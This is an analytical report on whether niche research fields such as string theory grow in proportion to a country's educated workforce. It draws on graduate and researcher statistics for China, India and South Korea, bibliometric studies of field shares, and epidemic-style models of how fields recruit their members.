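# Does a niche research field grow in proportion to a country's educated workforce?

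## What proportional growth means and how to test it

A niche research field is a specialised area with a small share of a country's researchers, roughly under one per cent. String theory and the search for gravitational waves are examples. A field of that size may have a few dozen members in a whole country. Over the past thirty years, China, South Korea and India have put far more people through university than ever before. The question is whether their niche fields grew along with the universities, and if so, how fast.

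The simplest answer is that a niche field grows in proportion to the number of graduates, so a country with twice as many graduates has twice as many string theorists. Some forecasts of how many people will work on AI alignment, the research that tries to make advanced AI systems act as intended, assume something like this, and there is some logic to it. If every graduate has a one in 100,000 chance of ending up in a given specialty, a country with 50 million graduates will have about 500 specialists, and a country with 100 million will have about 1,000. Chance would change totals this large by only a small percentage.

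Growth is proportional only if that chance stays at one in 100,000 as the universities expand, and it might not. A graduate can join a field only if somebody can teach it and somebody will pay for the work, and admitting more physics students doesn't provide either.

### Splitting field size into three factors

The one chance in 100,000 is really two chances multiplied together. Write

*N* = *W* × *r* × *s*

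where *N* is the number of people in the field and *W* is the educated workforce, meaning everyone in the country with a university degree. The fraction of those people who become researchers of any kind is *r*. The field share, *s*, is the fraction of researchers who belong to this particular field. With 50 million graduates, an *r* of one per cent and an *s* of one in a thousand, the field has 500 members.

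Growth factors multiply in the same way. If the workforce doubles, *r* stays constant and *s* rises by half, the field triples. The field therefore grows in proportion to the workforce only when *r* and *s* both stay constant, or when a change in one cancels a change in the other. For example, most of the new graduates from mass higher education might take jobs in offices and schools, halving *r*, while a government programme doubles *s*, the share of researchers in the field. But that would be a coincidence, and a forecaster should not rely on it.

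The breakdown also separates two claims that people easily confuse. The first, that a field grows in proportion to the number of graduates, requires both *r* and *s* to be steady. The second, that it grows in proportion to the number of *researchers*, requires only a steady *s*, so it can be true even if the first is false. The difference matters for forecasting because graduates are fairly easy to project (the students of the 2030s are already at school), while the number of researchers depends on what governments and companies decide to spend.

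### Workforce elasticity

Economists describe relationships like this with an elasticity. Here the workforce elasticity is the percentage change in a field's size that goes with a one per cent change in the educated workforce, and a value of 1 means proportional growth. For changes as big as those in Asian higher education the convenient form uses logarithms:

workforce elasticity = ln(field growth factor) / ln(workforce growth factor)

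If a country's workforce doubles while the field triples, the elasticity is ln 3 / ln 2, or 1.58. The ratio of their percentage growth is 2, since the field grew by 200 per cent and the workforce by 100 per cent. If the same thing happens again over the next decade, the workforce will have grown fourfold and the field ninefold. The ratio of percentages then rises to 2.67, although the relationship between the two hasn't changed, while the elasticity stays at 1.58.

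Putting the three factors into the formula gives

workforce elasticity = 1 + ln(growth in *r* × growth in *s*) / ln(growth in *W*)

so any departure from 1 comes from *r* and *s*. In the example their product rose by half.

The elasticity describes how a field and the workforce grew together, and doesn't establish that graduates caused the field's growth. It is also useless when the workforce barely changes. If the workforce grows by 5 per cent and the field by 50 per cent, the elasticity is above 8, but we learn very little about graduates from that. In very small fields, one or two people can change the result substantially. If the workforce doubles and a field goes from four people to twelve, the elasticity is 1.58 again, but if two of the twelve had taken other jobs, it would be 1.32. Finally, someone who starts university at eighteen will rarely finish a doctorate before their late twenties,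 so an expansion of undergraduate places can't increase the number of established researchers for about ten years.

### What the three accounts predict

If growth is proportional, the elasticity should be close to 1 in every country and period, once the delay has passed. Fields may differ in size, but each should keep its share. A sudden rise in the number of graduates should produce a proportional rise in every specialty.

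On the saturation account, a field levels off while the workforce keeps growing, perhaps because the field runs short of tractable problems or because a country needs only so many experts on one subject. The elasticity should then start near 1 and fall towards zero. One simple curve with this shape is *N* = *K* × *W* / (*W* + *H*), where *K* is the ceiling on the field's size and *H* is the workforce at which the field reaches half of that ceiling. Its elasticity is *H* / (*W* + *H*), which is close to 1 in a country with few graduates, one half when *W* equals *H*, and one tenth when *W* is nine times *H*. If this account is right, a forecast extrapolated from the early years will be much too high.

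In the third account, a field's size depends on institutions, specifically the number of posts (paid research positions in the field), whether the country has a founding group (the first few researchers, who train the others), and whether the state runs a programme for the subject. The workforce limits how large the field can get but otherwise matters little. If this account is correct, there should be no stable elasticity. Two fields in the same country, drawing on the same graduates, could have elasticities of 3 and 0 over the same decade, and growth should come in steps that match the dates of programmes and new institutes.

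A single measurement isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. An elasticity of 1 would fit the proportional account, but would equally fit a ministry expanding research posts at the same pace as student places. It would be more informative to hold the workforce fixed by comparing several fields within one country, or by following one field through a date when funding changed but the supply of graduates did not.

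### Graduates and researchers in three countries

The national figures alone, without data on any field, test the half of the proportional claim that concerns *r*. The student and graduate figures come from the Chinese education ministry's statistical communiqué, *2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026), and from *India's Higher Education Sector* (2026), by the Indian government's Press Information Bureau. The figures for science and engineering doctorates come from *International Comparisons and Global Competitiveness*, published by NCSES, the US government's centre for science statistics. The figures for Indian doctorates in all fields come from the news site Skill Outlook.

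Researcher numbers are in full-time equivalents (FTE), so a professor who spends half the week teaching counts as half a researcher. The recent rates per million people are UNESCO figures listed by Destatis, the German statistical office. Older UNESCO rates come from IndexMundi's *China*, *India* and *Researchers in R&D (per million people)*, and the Chinese totals are OECD data from CEIC's *China Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development*. "About" marks a total calculated from the rate per million and the population, and a dash marks a missing figure.

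| Measure | China | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in higher education | 48.7 million (2025) | 34.2 million (2014–15); 45.0 million (2023–24) | – |
| Graduates per year, all levels | 12.2 million (2025), without adult and online courses | 8.8 million (2014–15); 10.9 million (2023–24) | – |
| Doctorates per year, all fields | 112,900 (2025) | 21,830 (2013–14); 40,813 (2018–19) | – |
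| Doctorates per year, science and engineering | 34,440 (2015); 53,385 (2022) | 16,216 (2015); 22,515 (2021) | 6,240 (2015); 8,571 (2022) |
| Researchers, FTE | 471,400 (1991); 2,637,193 (2022) | about 150,000 (1996); about 360,000 (2020) | about 410,000 (2018); about 490,000 (2022) |
| Researchers per million people | 438 (1996); 1,849 (2022) | 152 (1996); 259 (2020) | 7,980 (2018); 9,435 (2022) |

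India's column stands out because its universities and colleges turn out nearly as many people each year as China's regular institutions do, yet China has about seven times as many researchers. India also has a larger share of educated people. NCSES's *International Comparisons of S&E Higher Education* puts the share of adults with at least a bachelor's degree in 2020 at about 13 per cent in India and 9 per cent in China. In that year China had roughly 1,600 researchers per million people and India 259, a ratio of a little over six. Adjusting for India's larger share of degree holders raises the ratio to about nine, and adjusting for its larger share of children lowers it to perhaps seven or eight. So *r* is something like seven or eight times as high in China as in India. If Indian graduates became researchers at the Chinese rate, and every field kept its present share, every research field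 in India would grow by that factor without any more students.

Most Indian graduates seem to go into work unrelated to research. The OECD (2026) reports that engineers, scientists and software professionals make up about 7 per cent of employment across its member and EU economies, and under 2 per cent in India. Some of the graduates who do become researchers work abroad. NCSES found that 86 per cent of Indian citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates on temporary visas between 2017 and 2019 were still living in the United States about five years after graduating. They add to American *N*, even if India paid for their schooling.

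Within India, too, different parts of higher education have grown at very different rates. Total enrolment rose by just under a third in the nine years to 2023–24, according to the Press Information Bureau, while the number of doctoral students nearly tripled, from 117,000 to 343,000. Enrolment in science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose by only 11.5 per cent. The elasticities against total enrolment are about 3.9 for doctoral students and 0.4 for science and technology. Doctoral enrolment therefore grew much faster than the total and science and technology enrolment much more slowly, even though one would expect proportional growth to be most likely in categories this broad, with hundreds of thousands or millions of students in each.

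The tripling of doctoral students doesn't guarantee a tripling of researchers later, either. India had about eight doctoral students for every hundred university and college teachers in 2014–15 and about twenty in 2023–24. Unless research jobs outside the universities grow quickly, many of these students will finish their doctorates without finding a post.

South Korea is at the other extreme. It has 9,435 researchers per million people, which is 36 times the Indian rate and second only to Liechtenstein in the Destatis list. Each year it awards around 166 science and engineering doctorates per million inhabitants, compared with 37 in China and 16 in India. With so many of its graduates already in research, South Korea has much less room than India to enlarge a small field by raising *r*. If a Korean field grows much faster than the workforce, its share of the country's researchers has probably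 risen.

China is the case where everything is growing fast. According to Xinhua's *China delivering world's largest high-quality education system* (2026), 55 million students graduated between 2021 and 2025, and the enrolment rate in higher education has more than doubled since 2012. But not all of those graduates belong in *W*. According to the ministry's communiqué, 5.7 million of the 12.2 million regular graduates of 2025 completed short vocational college courses, which don't lead to a university degree. A forecaster who uses the total number of graduates will overstate the flow into the educated workforce by nearly half of that total.

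Until 2008, most of the Chinese researcher series counted "scientists and engineers", a looser category than researchers. In 2009 China adopted the OECD's definition, and the number of researchers per million people fell from 1,176 to 847 in one year, even though the survey widened its coverage at the same time. The uncorrected rate grew 4.2-fold from 1996 to 2022. Splicing the series, by multiplying the growth before the break by the growth after it, gives about 5.9-fold. A field whose membership per million people grew tenfold over those years would have an elasticity against researchers of 1.6 on the uncorrected figures and 1.3 on the spliced ones. As CEIC notes, the OECD also withheld several Chinese research indicators in March 2023 over doubts about their coherence, and Chinese officials then confirmed errors in the business data and revised them.

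The number of researchers is also easy to confuse with the number of research personnel, which includes technicians and support staff. By the OECD's count, researchers make up 68 per cent of research personnel in the average OECD or EU country but 42 per cent in China. Comparing Chinese research personnel with another country's researchers overstates the number of Chinese researchers by a factor of 2.4.

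### Where the counts go wrong

The size of the field, *N*, is harder to measure than national totals. Most studies estimate it by counting authors in a database of papers, but that count can rise simply because the database covers more journals. Finocchi, Ribichini and Schaerf (2025), in *A large-scale temporal analysis of scientific production across disciplines and countries*, counted authors over thirty years in Scopus, Elsevier's index of research literature. Between the early 1990s and the late 2010s, the number of authors rose 2.84-fold, the number of papers 4.29-fold, and the number of journals and other sources in the index 2.33-fold. The researchers conclude that wider coverage can't explain all of the growth, which seems right, but it may explain a fair amount. Authors per indexed source rose by only 22 per cent. That figure overcorrects, because many of the journals really were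 new and new people wrote for them, but it gives an idea of the size of the problem. *W* comes from a census or labour survey and isn't inflated in this way, so wider coverage pushes the elasticity up. A niche field is especially exposed, because adding one specialist journal to the index can look like the start of a new research community. Dividing a field's papers by all of the country's papers removes some of the distortion, provided the index expanded about evenly across subjects.

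An author can also be counted in more than one subject or country. Finocchi and colleagues assign an author to a subject if at least five of the author's publications carry that label and the subject scores at least half as high as the author's main one. A physicist with twenty papers in physics and ten in materials science counts as a full member of both. Someone who publishes from Pune and then from Princeton within the same five-year window counts once in India and once in the United States. A doctoral student with three papers is not assigned to any subject, so the rule can undercount a young field with many doctoral students.

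Longer author lists cause a subtler error. If a hundred researchers each do one paper's worth of work a year and write alone, their country gets a hundred papers a year. If they instead split every paper equally with a colleague abroad, the same work yields two hundred papers with the country's name on them, and the field seems to have doubled. Fractional counting, which credits each partner with half a paper, brings the figure back to a hundred. Abramo and D'Angelo (2014), in *Assessing national strengths and weaknesses in research fields*, repeated their analysis with fractional counts for this reason. Fractional counting doesn't correct counts of authors, which also rise without any hiring when a laboratory begins to list its technicians and junior students on papers.

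Hardly any country could report how many researchers it has in each field, so counting researchers directly instead of papers is rarely possible. UNESCO's statistics sort research into only six fields, such as "natural sciences", according to Our World in Data's *Number of R&D researchers per million people*. They also include master's and doctoral students who do research, so enrolling more doctoral students can raise a country's researcher count before any of them gets a job. Records of doctorates aren't comparable between countries either, because China and Japan classify computer science as engineering.

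Abramo and D'Angelo found what seems to be the only exception, Italy, which officially places every university academic in exactly one of 370 narrow fields. The 200 fields they studied held 39,525 professors, so the average field had about 200, or half a per cent of the total, which is about the size of a niche field as defined here. A researcher could calculate *s* from Italy's staff records, at least for universities. Elsewhere, researchers have to make do with author counts, society membership lists or directories, and should use the same source throughout.

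Counting errors limit how precisely the test can measure elasticity. Suppose the workforce and the field both double, but the count of the field is off by up to 20 per cent at each end of the period. The field's measured growth could then be anywhere from 1.33-fold to threefold, and the elasticity anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6. If both had grown fourfold, the same errors would give a range of 0.7 to 1.3. Countries where higher education expanded enormously are therefore much better test cases than countries where it grew only a little. Even where the expansion was enormous, a measured elasticity of 1.2 is not evidence against proportional growth, but a value of 3 or zero would be.

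## What statistics on all fields show across countries

If every field grew in proportion to the educated workforce, a country's mix of fields would stay the same as its universities expanded. Databases of research papers cover every subject, so they provide a rough test of this. They show more about large subjects than about niche fields, but if even large subjects grow at very different rates, there is little reason to expect niche fields to grow in proportion to the workforce.

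### How unevenly fields have grown

Finocchi and colleagues sorted 15.8 million authors into 27 subject categories and followed them from 1991 to 2020, both worldwide and in the 19 countries of the G20. The total number of authors rose 2.84-fold, while the number in computer science rose almost tenfold, an elasticity of about 2.2 against all authors. Physics fell from first to fourth place among the categories in the physical sciences and engineering. Physics and arts and humanities were the only two categories in which the number of authors didn't rise between the early and the late 2010s. Demetrescu, Finocchi and colleagues (2022), in *On computer science research and its temporal evolution*, counted 728,374 authors in the same 19 countries and found that some areas of computer science had grown much more than others, and that the subject as a whole had grown fastest in China and India.

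Countries that built up their research late generally have much more uneven profiles than established ones. Finocchi and colleagues measured this by calculating each country's share of the world's authors in every category and how much those shares varied around their average. A country with 10 per cent of the world's authors in every category would have a spread of zero, while one with 5 per cent in half of the categories and 15 per cent in the other half would have a spread of 50 per cent of its average. China overtook the United States in the physical sciences and engineering in the early 2010s and is now second to it in the life sciences, but China, India and South Korea all lag in the social sciences and humanities. Finocchi and colleagues suspect that governments chose which subjects to build up first.

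An uneven profile is compatible with proportional growth, since a country could start out uneven and stay that way. But India and South Korea were active in a much broader range of subjects by the late 2010s than in the early 1990s, so some of their fields must have grown faster than others.

Total output also grew much faster in China and India than in South Korea. Between 2013 and 2023, the number of science and engineering papers rose 2.65-fold in China, 2.85-fold in India and 1.26-fold in South Korea, according to NCSES's *S&E publications in all fields for the 15 largest producing regions* (2025). Yearly counts in NCSES's *Publication Output by Geography and Scientific Field* show that India's output rose 2.58-fold from 2014 to 2023. That is about as fast as its doctoral enrolment grew over roughly the same years, and much faster than its total enrolment.

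The number of American papers grew by only about 6 per cent between 2010 and 2023, which makes differences between fields easier to see. Over that period, psychology papers rose by 30 per cent and computer science papers by 21 per cent, while materials science papers fell by 26 per cent and physics papers by 35 per cent. NCSES uses fractional counts, so some of the fall in physics may only mean that American physicists write more often with foreign colleagues. Even so, a gap this wide is hard to explain by the supply of graduates, which kept growing throughout. Each of these fields also has thousands of researchers, so a few people changing jobs can't account for the gap.

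### Comparing field shares between countries

Researchers who compare national profiles usually calculate a field's revealed comparative advantage (RCA), a measure they borrowed from the economics of trade. It is the field's share of a country's papers divided by its share of the world's papers:

RCA = (country's papers in the field / country's papers in all fields) / (world's papers in the field / world's papers in all fields)

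Suppose 50 of the 10,000 papers a country publishes in a year are on string theory, compared with 6,000 of the world's 3 million. String theory's share is 0.5 per cent in the country and 0.2 per cent in the world, so the RCA is 2.5. A value above 1 means that the country specialises in the field. The table gives values for 2023, calculated from NCSES's field shares.

| Field | Share of world papers | RCA, China | RCA, India | RCA, United States |
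|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health sciences | 22.9% | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1.58 |
| Engineering | 17.4% | 1.52 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Computer and information sciences | 12.9% | 1.06 | 2.21 | 0.72 |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 11.9% | 0.92 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Physics | 7.6% | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.66 |
| Chemistry | 5.7% | 1.35 | 1.23 | 0.52 |
| Social sciences | 5.3% | 0.27 | 0.34 | 1.56 |
| Materials science | 2.8% | 1.54 | 1.53 | 0.39 |

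Differences this large easily outweigh differences in total research output. China published more than twice as many papers as the United States in 2023, but fewer than half as many in the social sciences and more than eight times as many in materials science. India published about half as many papers as the United States overall, but 1.6 times as many in computer science. Scaling down the American computer science figure in proportion to total papers would therefore underestimate India's by a factor of three. The figures probably exaggerate how far China and India trail in the social sciences, because NCSES counts only papers with English titles and abstracts, and social scientists are more likely than chemists to write for readers in their own country.

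RCA works well for comparing countries in a single year, but it can mislead when used to measure growth, so the plain field share is safer for following one country over time. For example, a world might have two countries with 100 papers each, of which 40 are in engineering in country A and 10 in country B. Engineering makes up 25 per cent of the world's papers, so A has an RCA of 1.6 and B of 0.4. If A then triples its output in every field, its engineering share stays at 40 per cent, which means engineering has grown exactly in proportion to A's total output. But engineering now makes up 32.5 per cent of the world's papers, so the RCA falls to 1.23 in A and 0.31 in B, although neither country has changed its mix of fields. This matters in practice because China's share of the world's papers rose from 6 per cent in 2002 to 28 per cent in 2023.

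### How profiles change as countries get richer

*The latent structure of global scientific development* (Miao, Murray and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of national profiles. It divides about 36 million papers published between 1973 and 2017 into 143 disciplines and calculates the RCA of each discipline in 217 countries. The average discipline holds 0.7 per cent of all papers, so many of them are about as small as a niche field.

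They then asked which disciplines tend to go together. Two disciplines are close if countries that specialise in one usually specialise in the other. More exactly, the researchers calculated the chance that a country specialising in discipline *i* also specialises in *j*, and the chance that a country specialising in *j* also specialises in *i*, and took the smaller of the two as the measure of closeness. A network of disciplines linked in this way splits into three clusters:

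- Natural: subjects such as geology, entomology, agriculture and parasitology, many of which depend on local natural resources or deal with diseases common in poor countries.
- Physical: chemistry, applied physics, astronomy and most of engineering.
- Societal: psychiatry, nursing, cancer research, education, sociology and other subjects concerned with people's welfare.

Low-income countries specialise almost entirely in the Natural cluster. Some lower-middle-income countries also specialise in the Physical cluster, and upper-middle-income countries have a more even mix. High-income countries are either balanced across all three clusters or lie between Natural and Societal. China belongs to the Physical cluster.

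If a country's research becomes more evenly spread across fields as the country gets richer, its fields can't all have an elasticity of 1. Fields it neglected at first, such as the social sciences in China, have to grow faster than its total research output, and the fields it first concentrated on have to grow more slowly. An elasticity measured for Chinese materials science would therefore be a poor guide to Chinese sociology, even for the same years and the same pool of graduates.

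Miao and colleagues also studied how countries acquire new specialities. For each discipline, they calculated a density, which is the share of its total closeness to other disciplines that comes from disciplines the country already specialises in. When the density is 0.1 higher, the chance that the country will specialise in the discipline within the next five-year period rises by about 3 percentage points. The chance of losing an existing speciality falls by about 9 points, so related fields seem to matter even more for keeping a speciality than for gaining one. The effect is strongest in poor countries. String theory is therefore unlikely to take off in a country that has plenty of graduates but does little mathematics or theoretical physics.

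Some specialities have particular origins. Chile became a centre of astronomy, despite spending relatively little on science, because its remote mountains suit observatories. Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan are still strong in applied physics, which Miao and colleagues attribute to the Soviet Union's priorities. If they are right, those priorities still affect the three countries' field shares decades after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. That favours the institutional account, although it could also fit a proportional account in which each country keeps the field shares it inherited.

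*The Scientific Competitiveness of Nations* (Cimini, Gabrielli and Sylos Labini, 2014) examined whether successful countries concentrate on a few subjects or spread over many. It used citations from 1996 to 2012 to identify which countries ranked in the top ten in each of 296 subjects. The leading countries made the top ten in nearly all of them, while weaker countries did so in only a few, mostly ones in which many other countries were also competitive. The researchers concluded that successful countries tend to be diversified. Part of this pattern reflects size, because a big country collects many citations in every subject. When the researchers compared their table with random tables in which each country kept its number of top-ten places, the overlap was only 0.7 standard deviations above chance, which is weak evidence. When they ranked countries by citations per dollar of university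 research spending instead, the overlap was 8 standard deviations above chance.

Miao and colleagues found no strong sign of this overlap. In their data, countries were becoming more specialised in one of the three clusters relative to each other, even as each broadened its own range. The two findings are compatible because a top-ten place depends on a country's total citations, or on its citations per dollar, so a strong country can reach the top ten in a subject that gets less than the usual share of its effort. RCA removes the country's overall strength and measures only how its research is divided among subjects. A large and rich research system is therefore likely to have some people in almost any niche field, but its size is a poor guide to what share of its researchers they will be.

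Cimini and colleagues also compared citations with university research spending, which pays for posts. Across 40 countries, total citations rose with spending to the power 0.94, so a country that spent twice as much received about 1.9 times as many citations. The correlation was 0.97. This is probably the strongest regularity in any of these studies, but it concerns the whole research system, not any one field.

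### Why small fields fluctuate more

Even if a niche field did grow in proportion to the workforce on average, it might not do so in any given decade. Matia, Amaral and colleagues (2005), in *Scaling Phenomena in the Growth Dynamics of Scientific Output*, measured how much yearly growth rates vary in research systems of different sizes. They used the papers of 124 countries from 1980 to 2001, of 916 European and American institutions from 1991 to 2001, and of 2,330 Flemish scientists. The growth rate is the logarithm of one year's output divided by the previous year's, and its standard deviation, σ, falls with size, *S*, according to a power law:

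σ(*S*) ∝ *S*^(−β)

For countries, β was 0.32 ± 0.05, which means that a country with a thousandth of another's output has growth rates about nine times as variable. β was 0.39 for European institutions, 0.30 for American ones, and between 0.22 and 0.28 for individual scientists, depending on how the researchers counted joint papers.

If researchers came and went independently of each other, β would be 0.5, and the larger of those two countries would be about 32 times as steady as the smaller one. The lower exponent means that large research systems are less steady than this, presumably because researchers in the same country share budgets and policies, so many of them gain or lose funding together. China and South Korea both deviated strongly from the world's average growth rate in the 1980s and less so in the 1990s. Matia and colleagues suggest that such large deviations reflect a distinctive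 science policy.

They didn't measure fields, so applying the law to a niche field is an extrapolation. If the law does hold, and the yearly growth rate of a country's total output has a standard deviation of 3 per cent, the growth rate of a field with a thousandth of that output would have a standard deviation of about 27 per cent. If each year's deviation is independent of the last, the deviations add up over ten years to a standard deviation of about 0.85 in the logarithm of the field's output, enough to more than double the field or cut it by more than half. In a decade when the workforce doubles, a field whose true elasticity is 1 could easily have a measured elasticity anywhere from about −0.2 to 2.2. If the workforce quadruples over twenty years, the margin is still about 0.9 in either direction.

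Headcounts probably vary less than this. A professor who publishes nothing one year still has a post, and a year with few papers is often followed by one with many, so the deviations partly cancel out. But the calculation suggests that margins based on counting errors alone are too narrow, and that one small field in one country is weak evidence for or against proportional growth.

### Papers per researcher

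Several studies report that scientific output grows almost exactly in proportion to size, but they measure size by the number of researchers, not by a country's educated workforce. *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared the number of papers with the number of authors in 851 subfields of physics, 767 of mathematics and 129 of economics. The exponents were 1.036, 1.074 and 1.010, where 1 means that papers rise in exact proportion to authors. A subfield of physics with twice as many authors as another has about 2.05 times as many papers. *The Emergence of Heterogeneous Scaling in Research Institutions* (Burghardt, He and colleagues, 2020) found much the same for individual institutions in computer science, physics, mathematics and sociology. As an institution grows, its researchers form larger teams and collaborate more, but the number of papers per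 researcher stays roughly constant.

Both results are about the ratio of papers to *N*, the number of people in a field, whereas the proportional account is about the ratio of *N* to *W*, the educated workforce. If a government kept the number of string theorists at 50 while the workforce doubled, papers per researcher could stay constant while the workforce elasticity was zero. The model that Burghardt and colleagues built to explain their data adds a new researcher at every step and determines only which institution hires them. The total number of researchers is an input, so the model can't explain why a field is large or small.

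These studies give some support for counting papers instead of people. If papers per author hardly depend on a field's size, paper counts are a reasonable substitute, at least within one discipline. They work less well between disciplines or where team sizes differ. Papers on particle storage rings and colliders have nearly 18 authors on average, and when Dong and colleagues excluded papers with more than ten authors, the exponent for physics rose to 1.091. The close fit is also partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified authors from the papers, so everyone they counted had published at least once.

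### Cities of the same size

*On Scaling of Scientific Knowledge Production in U.S. Metropolitan Areas* (Nomaler, Frenken and Heimeriks, 2014) compares research output with population instead of the number of researchers, which is closer to this report's question. It covers papers published between 1996 and 2008 in 923 urban areas, from small towns to New York. On average, output rose with population to the power 1.68, so a city with twice as many inhabitants published about 3.2 times as many papers. The exponent varied by discipline, from 1.72 in medicine to 0.85 in veterinary science and 0.69 in dentistry.

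Population accounts for 63 per cent of the variation in countries' total research output (on a logarithmic scale). It accounts for less in 25 of the 27 disciplines, and for as little as 42 per cent in economics and veterinary science. The output of a niche field would probably be even harder to predict from population than that of a whole discipline.

The fit is poorest among small and mid-sized cities. Most of them publish very little, but a few publish far more than their population would suggest. Ames, Iowa, with about 80,000 inhabitants, produced some 16,000 papers because Iowa State University is there. Nomaler and colleagues interpret the wide spread as a sign of critical mass, meaning that a city needs a minimum amount of research in a discipline before it can become a centre for it. But the data would look much the same without critical mass if universities were simply large and few,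 so that a town either has one or doesn't. Under either explanation, cities with equal populations can differ enormously in research depending on whether an institution was founded there.

At the other end of the scale, New York published 253,000 papers where the formula predicts 774,000. Nomaler and colleagues think high rents are a more likely cause than saturation, and a national field has no obvious equivalent of high rents. A city like Ames can also recruit students and professors from all over the United States, whereas a country whose graduates tend to leave, and which attracts few foreigners, depends much more on its own supply of educated people. The study therefore probably understates how much the workforce matters nationally.

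### Why cross-sections cannot establish cause

Most of these studies are cross-sections, which compare many countries or cities at one time. Countries with more graduates usually have more researchers in any given field, but they also tend to have more money, older universities and more laboratories, and a cross-section can't separate the effects of these. Nomaler and colleagues list several explanations for their own result that don't involve large cities making research more productive: staff and students may prefer living in large cities, productive scientists may move to elite universities that happen to be there, or governments may favour those cities in funding. *Urban Scaling and the Production Function for Cities* likewise disclaims any causal relation between the scaling patterns of cities and their productivity.

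Following countries over time helps, but with so few countries, a single one can determine the result. Miao and colleagues found that publishing more in the Physical cluster predicted faster economic growth, but when they left out China, the estimated effect halved and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They also found that national income and the number of papers each predict the other's growth, and concluded that country-level data often can't support reliable claims about cause. A regression of field size on graduates would have the same weakness, since China's expansion of higher education would dominate it.

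Another problem is that the slope of a cross-section describes how large and small countries differ, which may not be how any one country changes as it grows. Better data on money or universities wouldn't solve this. Burghardt and colleagues found this discrepancy in their data on institutions, where the cross-sectional relationship between size and collaboration didn't represent how most institutions had developed. The discrepancy could be extreme for countries. Suppose three countries have 1 million, 10 million and 100 million graduates, and 10, 100 and 1,000 string theorists. If all three then double their number of graduates while their numbers of string theorists stay the same, cross-sections from before and after the doubling would both give an exponent of exactly 1, although the true elasticity in every country was zero.

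## How a small field recruits its members

Comparing countries doesn't explain how a field gets from ten researchers to a hundred. Somebody has to interest and train each new member, and in a small field that is usually someone who already works in it. The process looks a little like the spread of an infection, and since the 1960s researchers have described it with the mathematics of epidemics. Vitanov and Ausloos (2012), in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion*, review more than a dozen models of this family. A simple version, in which people join through personal contact and leave at a steady rate, is

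d*A*/d*t* = *bA*(1 − *A*/*P*) − *cA*

- *A* is the number of active researchers in the field (the *N* of the earlier formula), and d*A*/d*t* is the number by which it grows per year.
- *P* is the pool, meaning everyone who could be drawn into the field, including those already in it.
- *b* is the recruitment rate, the number of people each researcher would bring in per year if nobody else in the pool had joined yet.
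- *c* is the exit rate, the fraction of researchers who retire, change subject or leave research each year.

The term 1 − *A*/*P* is the fraction of the pool that hasn't joined the field. Recruitment slows as this fraction shrinks, because more of the people that members meet have already joined.

### Early growth and the ceiling

In a young field, *A* is tiny compared with *P*, so 1 − *A*/*P* is close to 1 and the equation reduces to d*A*/d*t* = (*b* − *c*)*A*. The field grows at a rate of about *b* − *c* a year, regardless of *P*. With the same *b* and *c*, fields with pools of a thousand and a million people initially grow at the same rate.

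Growth stops when recruits only just replace leavers, which happens when *b*(1 − *A*/*P*) = *c*. Solving for *A* gives the ceiling:

*A* = *P*(1 − *c*/*b*)

The ceiling is proportional to the pool. If *c* is larger than *b*, there is no ceiling to reach and the field dies out.

Suppose *b* is 0.35 and *c* is 0.10. Early growth is 25 per cent a year (28 per cent with compounding within the year), and the ceiling is 1 − 0.10/0.35, or 71 per cent of the pool. The table shows how a field that starts with ten researchers grows from a pool of 1,000 and from a pool of 2,000.

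| Years since the start | Researchers, pool of 1,000 | Researchers, pool of 2,000 | Gain from doubling the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 105 | 113 | 7% |
| 20 | 484 | 730 | 51% |
| 30 | 688 | 1,325 | 93% |
| 40 | 712 | 1,419 | 99% |

Doubling the pool barely changes the field's size for the first ten years but eventually doubles it. In the saturation curve described earlier, the workforce instead matters most at the beginning.

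It also means that a measured elasticity can be badly misleading for a young field. If the workforce grows by 5 per cent a year and the field by 25, the elasticity is 5, although extra graduates have contributed almost nothing. Once the field is mature, it grows at the same rate as the pool and the elasticity falls to 1. (With a pool that grows by 5 per cent a year, the field settles at 57 per cent of it instead of 71, because it is always catching up with the newcomers.)

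The first of two assumptions is that the pool, *P*, grows in line with the educated workforce. A country can double its graduates without doubling the pool for string theory, which consists of people with advanced training in theoretical physics who would consider the subject.

The second is that *b* doesn't depend on *P*. It does in the word-of-mouth model that Vitanov and Ausloos describe, where each member recruits in proportion to the number of people who haven't joined. Doubling the pool then doubles *b* to 0.70 and raises early growth from 25 to 60 per cent a year. A larger pool will speed up recruitment if supervisors can't find enough suitable students, but not if they can take only one or two at a time. The limit on places seems more likely in most research fields, so a larger pool probably doesn't speed up early growth, though a country with very few physics graduates may be an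 exception.

### A cap on posts

So far every recruit finds a job. If the field has only *Q* posts, the most researchers it can sustain is

*A*max = the smaller of *Q* and *P*(1 − *c*/*b*)

In the example, a field with 300 posts and a pool of 1,000 people fills its posts after about sixteen years. Without that limit, it would have grown to 714 members. With a pool of 2,000, the field fills its posts after fourteen and a half years, a little over a year sooner, and still stops at 300.

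From then on, the number of openings equals departures plus new posts. *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors* models the hiring of American academics the same way. With 300 posts and an exit rate of 0.10, there are 30 openings a year, while the recruitment term of the equation produces 74 candidates a year from the smaller pool and 89 from the larger one. More graduates mean more competition for the same 30 places, and the elasticity is zero until someone funds more posts. Such competition is common in American engineering, where *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* puts the chance of a tenure-track post at 10 to 20 per cent in many disciplines.

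### Fitting the model to real fields

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, added an apprenticeship to the contact model, a period when a person has encountered the subject but not yet published on it. They fitted this fuller model to six fields: cosmological inflation, cosmic strings, prions, H5N1 influenza, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing. It fit all six closely. The estimated apprenticeships lasted 1.4 to 5 years, about the length of a doctorate or a postdoctoral position. The estimated time people stayed active ranged from about six months in cosmic strings to ten years in carbon nanotubes.

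The model's close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model has nine adjustable numbers (five rates and four starting values) and the data are cumulative counts of authors, which make smooth curves and can't fall when people leave. The researchers also inferred the size of the pool from the same curves instead of counting it. They acknowledge that they would need better data to tell whether a field grows because new people enter the pool or because it recruits faster from the existing pool. A test of proportional growth has to distinguish between these two causes.

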